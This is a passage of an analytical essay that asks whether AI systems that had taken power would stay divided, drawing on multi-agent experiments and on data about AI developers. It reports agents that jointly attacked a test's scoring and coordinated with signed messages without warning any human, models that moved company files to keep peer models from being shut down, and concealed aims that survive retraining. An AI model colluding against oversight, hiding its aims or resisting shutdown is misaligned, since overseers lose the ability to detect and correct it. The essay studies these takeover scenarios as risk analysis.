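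The agents that made these sacrifices to help others often had little to lose. Many of the volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own scores, and one with plenty of time left agreed only after reasoning that its prospects were "already near zero." The agent that had invented one kind of risky experiment canceled its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the danger to its task too great.

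Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as trying to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely. Even so, a shared interest seems to explain why most agents joined. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained the agents to work with other agents in some situations, so part of their helpfulness may have been habit.

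The agents also quarreled. Many ignored requests to leave shared files alone. One agent found that its team's work had been overwritten and called the culprit reckless or malicious. Another announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off something that agent had not wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

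The agents had built only part of what AI rulers would need for binding commitments, because a signature proves who made a promise but doesn't enforce it, though they had built that part in less than five days. Most of the quarrels were about clumsiness and misunderstandings, and none divided the board into lasting factions.

No agent is known to have warned a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a half-percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all would stay silent would be about 0.2 percent. The argument that large conspiracies give themselves away assumes this independence, which the agents clearly lacked. But they also had no reward for informing and saw no easy way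 to reach anybody. An arrangement like Drexler's would provide both, so it might have worked better.

The incident favors the view that AI systems would reach agreements with one another. An important reservation is that the agents wanted test scores, which all of them could have, whereas two AI rulers cannot both have the same power plant. Anthropic's three instances had a conflict of this kind over a single program, and they were fighting within hours.

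The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, and warn that its summaries may have made the agents look better coordinated and better intentioned than they were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

### Copies, families and colors

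AI rulers might treat one another differently depending on who they thought the others were. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a two-player game. In each of 20 rounds, each player receives 10 points and can put any number of them into a pot. The pot grows by 60 percent, and the players split it equally. If both put in everything, each ends the round with 16 points. If one puts in everything and the other puts in nothing, the first ends with 8 and the second with 18.

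Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves, which was untrue in these games. When both players had instructions to favor the common good, models gave less to a supposed copy, with GPT-4o giving about 2.3 points less per round. When both had instructions to favor their own payoff, GPT-4o gave a supposed copy about 3 points more. Most differences shrank to less than a point after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking the models for reasons.

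The models are now old, and the effect reverses with the instructions, so it is weak evidence for any view. But it suggests that people shouldn't count on an AI to be generous to its copies just because they are copies.

Labels had a more consistent effect in larger groups. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games that the whole group won or lost together. In one game, the agents had to elect a single leader with three-quarters of the votes. In another, they had to vote members out by a two-thirds majority until only a few remained. No agent gained anything by favoring its own family or lost anything by being voted out.

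In every experiment, the agents split along family lines when they could see which family each of them belonged to, and never when they could not. The split lowered the groups' success rate from 96 percent to 81 percent and made decisions take about 30 percent more rounds. The effect was worst in the game where agents had to choose whom to remove, in which visible families reduced success by 39 percent in groups of 12.

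Factions formed around the agents' labels and had little to do with their actual families. Del Giudice and colleagues found this when they gave every agent a false family name, and again when they used colors such as teal and maroon instead.

This is the best experimental support so far for the view that AI rulers would be divided, since these agents split into camps even though they had nothing to compete for. But the split depended on labels, so two AI rulers that wanted to unite might only have to stop announcing who built them, or adopt a common name. The models were also fairly small open-weight ones, and most of the groups still reached agreement.

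If a color can divide AI systems from one another, the label "human" might also divide them from people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The table shows how often the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Share of cases in which the model adopted it |
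|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3 percent |
| AI assistants, in a group that also included humans | 17.4 percent |
| Humans | 11.8 percent |
| Models of the same family | 16.4 percent |
| GPT models, as a rival family | 6.9 percent |
| Members of the model's own color group | 16.4 percent |
| Members of the other color group | 4.2 percent |

The models followed other AI systems somewhat more than they followed people, but they distrusted a rival family of models much more than they distrusted people. Participants labeled as human did not have a significantly different effect from participants without labels. These results modestly support the view that people could find an ally among divided AI rulers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models may treat people differently because training rewards deference to humans. Misaligned AI rulers might have lost that deference.

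Reasoning also weakened the pattern. When the models worked through each question before answering, participants with no group label swayed them only 6.7 percent of the time. Averaged across the different kinds of group, labeling participants as members of the model's own side or the other side did not significantly change that figure. AI rulers planning a war would presumably think before choosing an ally, so a preference that disappears after a few lines of reasoning would probably matter little to them.

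### An experiment with workers in it

In all these studies, the systems' behavior depended more on whether their goals were compatible than on whether the systems were related. But their goals came from users or from a test and lasted for hours or days. An agent that conceded a programming contest gave up nothing it would otherwise have kept. Above all, none of the systems needed human workers, and nobody offered to help one system against another. The studies therefore give some evidence on whether AI rulers would be divided, but very little on whether people could use the division.

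An experiment to distinguish between the three views would need to include workers. Researchers could build a simulated economy in which two AI systems with conflicting goals each run power plants and factories and depend on human volunteers for labor. The volunteers could work for either system, strike against one of them, or sell one system information about the other. What each side won in one round would carry over to the next, so losing would have lasting effects. The researchers would then compare the volunteers' final share of the resources with their share in an otherwise identical economy under a single AI ruler.

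| View | Do the two AI systems settle? | Workers' final share, compared with a single ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Divided rulers leave openings | Rarely, or late | Higher |
| AI systems come to terms | Usually, and early | About the same |
| People gain little from rivalry | Rarely | About the same or lower |

The researchers would have to measure both the number of settlements, to tell the second view from the third, and the workers' share, to tell the first from the third.

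Researchers could also change one condition at a time. They could compare two instances of one model with models from two developers, allow or forbid deals that the simulation enforces, and vary how soon machines replace the workers. The view that AI systems would come to terms relies heavily on enforceable deals, so it would be considerably stronger if the systems made peace without them. If workers gained from rivalry only while they were irreplaceable, the experiment would show roughly how long an opening for revolt lasts.

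Another version of the experiment would replace the volunteers with a third AI system that did the same work and had the same power. If the two rulers made better offers to that system than to people, they would be favoring their own kind. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* already includes a small test of this sort. A model has an equally good history with an AI peer and a human partner. It must clear a server that holds an important file for each, and it has room to save only one. In some runs, models made room for both by moving company files. Designers of a larger experiment would have to decide in advance whether to block such workarounds or count them as results.

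The hardest part would be getting the systems to behave as rulers might. Developers train their models to be helpful, and a model that recognizes a simulation may just act out the role it has been given. In a closed setting, researchers could train some models to pursue their own goals and let them compete for something they could use, such as computing time for later rounds. They could then repeat the experiment with each new generation of models to see whether the workers' share falls as the systems get better at making deals.

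## Whether separate developers and states would keep AI systems divided

The number of AI rulers after a real takeover would depend largely on the companies and governments that develop AI before it, whereas researchers can choose the number in a simulated economy. If one developer were far ahead, its model might take power alone, and workers would have no rivalry to exploit. Several equally advanced developers might still produce models with much the same goals.

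### How many AI powers there would be

Three American companies lead AI development in late 2026, and their models are close in ability. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work into an index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google's model was ahead of Anthropic's until Fable 5.2 came out in November.

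Users rate some models higher than others. On the website Arena, people vote for one of two anonymous answers. In the late November ranking, published in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 1527 points, a Meta model is fourth, and Fable 5.2 is seventh with 1503. The 24-point gap between Gemini and Fable means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 53 percent of the time.

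Developers' leads have also been short. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the group's capabilities index for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. If that pattern continued, an AI able to seize power would soon have rivals of similar ability.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months, or 8 points on its index. By October they were six to seven months behind in hacking skill, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models as a whole have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI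 ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a possible gap of up to nine months. Some of the recent widening between closed and open-weight models comes from a change in the tests used. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added new tests to its index in October, the gap grew from 3 points to 12.

A lead of a few months could matter much more if progress sped up. If models improved three times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 24 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 8. A gap of 24 points is about the difference between GPT-4o, released in 2024, and GPT-5.2, released at the end of 2025. The rankings also leave out models that developers have not released, and a takeover could well begin with one of those. But an AI half a year behind could still be a formidable power if it ruled a state with nuclear weapons and a large share of the world's factories.

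Computing power limits how many instances an AI ruler could run, much as money limited how many soldiers a human ruler could pay. The table uses median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which measures computing power in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | Share of the five developers' total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28 percent |
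| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19 percent |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 16 percent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10 percent |

No developer has a majority, and the estimates are rough enough that Google may have been ahead of OpenAI. The order could also change soon. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If their computing power grew at the same rate as their spending, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in the spring of 2027.

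OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and SpaceX rents some of its own to Anthropic and Google. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. An AI that captured Amazon's data centers could switch off any rival that rented space in them. It could also take over chips that the leading developers do not use, which Epoch AI thinks are probably most of the total. After a takeover, divisions between AI rulers might therefore depend more on which company owned the data centers than on which model each ruler was.

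AI computing power is distributed very unevenly between states. The United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, according to an estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's largest site in Tennessee.

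According to an older argument, China could make up for having less computing power by concentrating it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that the United States has about five times as much as China, spread among many companies, and describes a scenario in which China puts two-thirds of its own into one national project. If the ratio is 16 to one, such a project would only match an American developer with 4 percent of its country's total. OpenAI probably passed that level some time ago.

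### What keeps developers and states apart

Developers sell to the same customers and guard what they know. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitting to some hesitation before publishing measurements that would show competitors where OpenAI stood. OpenAI's leaders also argue that competition helps keep power from concentrating in a single organization, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

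American controls on chip exports separate American and Chinese developers more sharply. Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, but the US government has tightened the rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips and that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Huawei cannot quickly make up for the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

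These controls might also make war between AI rulers more likely, because they reduce the shared dependence that gives rivals a reason to keep the peace. Nvidia and Google both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips. An American AI and a Chinese AI with separate chip industries would have less to lose from attacking each other's suppliers.

Antitrust law hinders agreements between AI developers in the United States because it forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety,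 while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage safety discussions with competitors.

All these barriers act on people and companies. Two AI systems that had escaped human control would have no reason to obey antitrust law.

### What draws them together

A merger of leading developers would be the simplest way for several AI powers to become one. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Keeping such a promise would turn a narrow lead into a near-monopoly. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in 2026, however, changed xAI's owner without reducing the number of developers.

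Governments could order developers to combine, most plausibly if they feared losing to another country. The resulting national project would probably replace several competing models with one. Each state would then have a more unified AI, and the main division would be between states.

Developers have also begun to discuss slowing down together. In September 2026 Amodei called for them to "pace the frontier," and Altman agreed, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also reports that Amodei wants a federal law placing outside assessors inside the companies, because voluntary measures would not bind everyone.

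A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

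They suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave a probability of one quarter to the word that came next would have a perplexity of 4. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and usually measure it after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but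 scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3.

Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models and of whether they can evade monitoring. A company might also have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

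So far this consists of two proposals and some published data, with no enforceable agreement. If a limit took effect, it would tend to make developers more equal, because the leader would stop at the limit while the others caught up. Several developers would then have equally capable models, which is when a takeover would be most likely to produce several rulers. An effective limit would also make a takeover less likely.

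In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, and doubts that people in Washington will ever consider the lead large enough. If American developers were seven months ahead of China's and spent all seven on safety work, the two hostile states would have models of about equal strength. If American developers never slowed down, an American AI would be more likely to have no serious foreign rival.

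### Whether separate ownership means separate aims

Even bitter rivals can build models that closely resemble each other. Pretraining teaches a model to predict an enormous amount of text, and developers draw that text from much the same places. Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and that much of the text in Chinese apps stays inside those apps. As a result, Chinese and American developers largely pretrain on the same, mostly Western, internet, and their models start out with many of the same facts and assumptions.

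Competition can also make the later stages of training more alike, and developers who copy one another's methods may copy the same mistakes. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often then take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "a cool dynamic" but objects that Anthropic is also drawing others into a race.

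Some developers send another company's model a great many questions and train their own model to give similar answers, a practice called distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that a US government memorandum of April 2026 accused entities based mainly in China of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, considers distillation one of the main reasons that Chinese models are close to American ones. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on it.

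A distilled model learns whatever shows in the original's answers, which could include its style, errors and refusals. It is less clear whether the distilled model would also learn hidden aims. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made one model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favor owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. Rival developers normally start from different base models, so distillation between them would probably pass on visible habits more readily than hidden aims.

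Models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared errors especially often, even when they came from different companies.

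Models' values may also be converging. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that more capable models made more similar choices when asked to choose between two outcomes.

AI rulers that reason alike could find it easier to settle disputes, since they might disagree less about who would win a war. But similar values do not guarantee unity, because two AIs that each put their own survival first are still rivals.

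Models from different developers differ a great deal in how often they cooperate in games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models behaved much alike in auctions and other contests, but differed widely in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent. Differences between developers explained more of the variation than model size, reasoning ability or generation.

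The 48-fold figure overstates how different AI rulers would be, because GPT-5 Nano is a very small model. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 56.2 percent, so Opus 4.6 cooperated only about one and a half times as often as GPT-5.4. These larger models also played only against fixed strategies, and only once in each combination, so their rates are imprecise.

Knowing the developer also doesn't help much in predicting how its next model will behave. Across OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent to 1.5 percent over a few generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent over about the same period. If such habits divided AI rulers, the next round of training might end the division or create a new one.

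The models knew that most of the games would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperated in the early rounds and still did so more than half the time in the ninth, but it never cooperated in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round. Two AI rulers with a pact would be in a similar position if one grew strong enough to attack the other safely. If the stronger ruler behaved like Gemini 3 Pro, it would then break the pact.

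Differences between developers' systems might grow as computing power shifts from pretraining to the later stages of training, where each company decides what to reward. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while the later stages' share rose from 5 percent to 55 percent. But many of the rewards are for similar tasks, such as writing working code, so two companies might independently produce the same unintended aim in their systems.

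### One model in rival hands

Counting developers can give a misleading picture of how divided AI systems are when rivals use the same model. The investment firms Jump Trading and Balyasny both use Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS. Each firm wants its instances to make money for it, sometimes at the other's expense, but all the instances share the same weights and any hidden aims their training may have given them.

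Armies could end up in a similar position. Suppose seven equally strong states each give an AI control of their weapons. Four use one model, two use another and one uses a third. Each state has only a seventh of the total force, but if the instances of the first model worked together, they would have four-sevenths and could defeat the rest.

Cooperation between AI systems would depend on whether their aims were compatible. In experiments, instances of one model fought over conflicting orders but cooperated when their interests matched. If each instance cared only about the state it served, borders would matter as much as they did under human rule.

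Whether AI systems stay divided also depends partly on who holds the weights. A closed model normally runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer, or an AI that had captured the developer, could change or stop every customer's instances at once. Users of an open-weight model run their own copies and can retrain them, and each round of retraining could make the copies more different from one another. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove such a model's safeguards. However, retraining might change only how a copy behaves and leave in place an aim that it had learned to conceal.

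Mistaking one ruler for two could be disastrous for workers. A repair crew might offer to sabotage a neighboring state's power lines on behalf of its own ruler. If the two rulers were instances of one model and already on the same side, the offer would go straight to the ruler it was meant to hurt.

### What would make division more or less likely

A sudden acceleration in AI research would probably reduce the number of AI powers more than anything else. Today's leading developers are close in capability partly because each has had time to respond to the others' releases. If one of them used AI to make a year's progress in a month, the rest might never have time to respond, and its model could take control without anyone's agreement.

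Chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation would weaken Chinese models and make them less able to hold out against an American AI. But these measures would also push Chinese developers to train in their own way on their own hardware, so any rival that survived would be less like the American models and less dependent on the same suppliers. The first effect is already visible in the widening gap between American and Chinese models, while the second is more speculative.

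An open-weight model that matched the best closed ones would increase the number of owners of powerful AI but not the number of different models. If many governments adopted it because it was cheap, the world might look more divided even though most of its armies used copies of the same model. To avoid this, governments could use models from several developers, train them separately and check whether they still gave the same answers.

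AI systems seem most likely to be divided if two or more hostile states have models of similar strength, trained separately and running on hardware that their rivals cannot switch off. In late 2026 the United States and China partly meet the hardware condition, as China is becoming less dependent on American chips. But Chinese models are trained on much the same text as American ones and remain at least several months behind.
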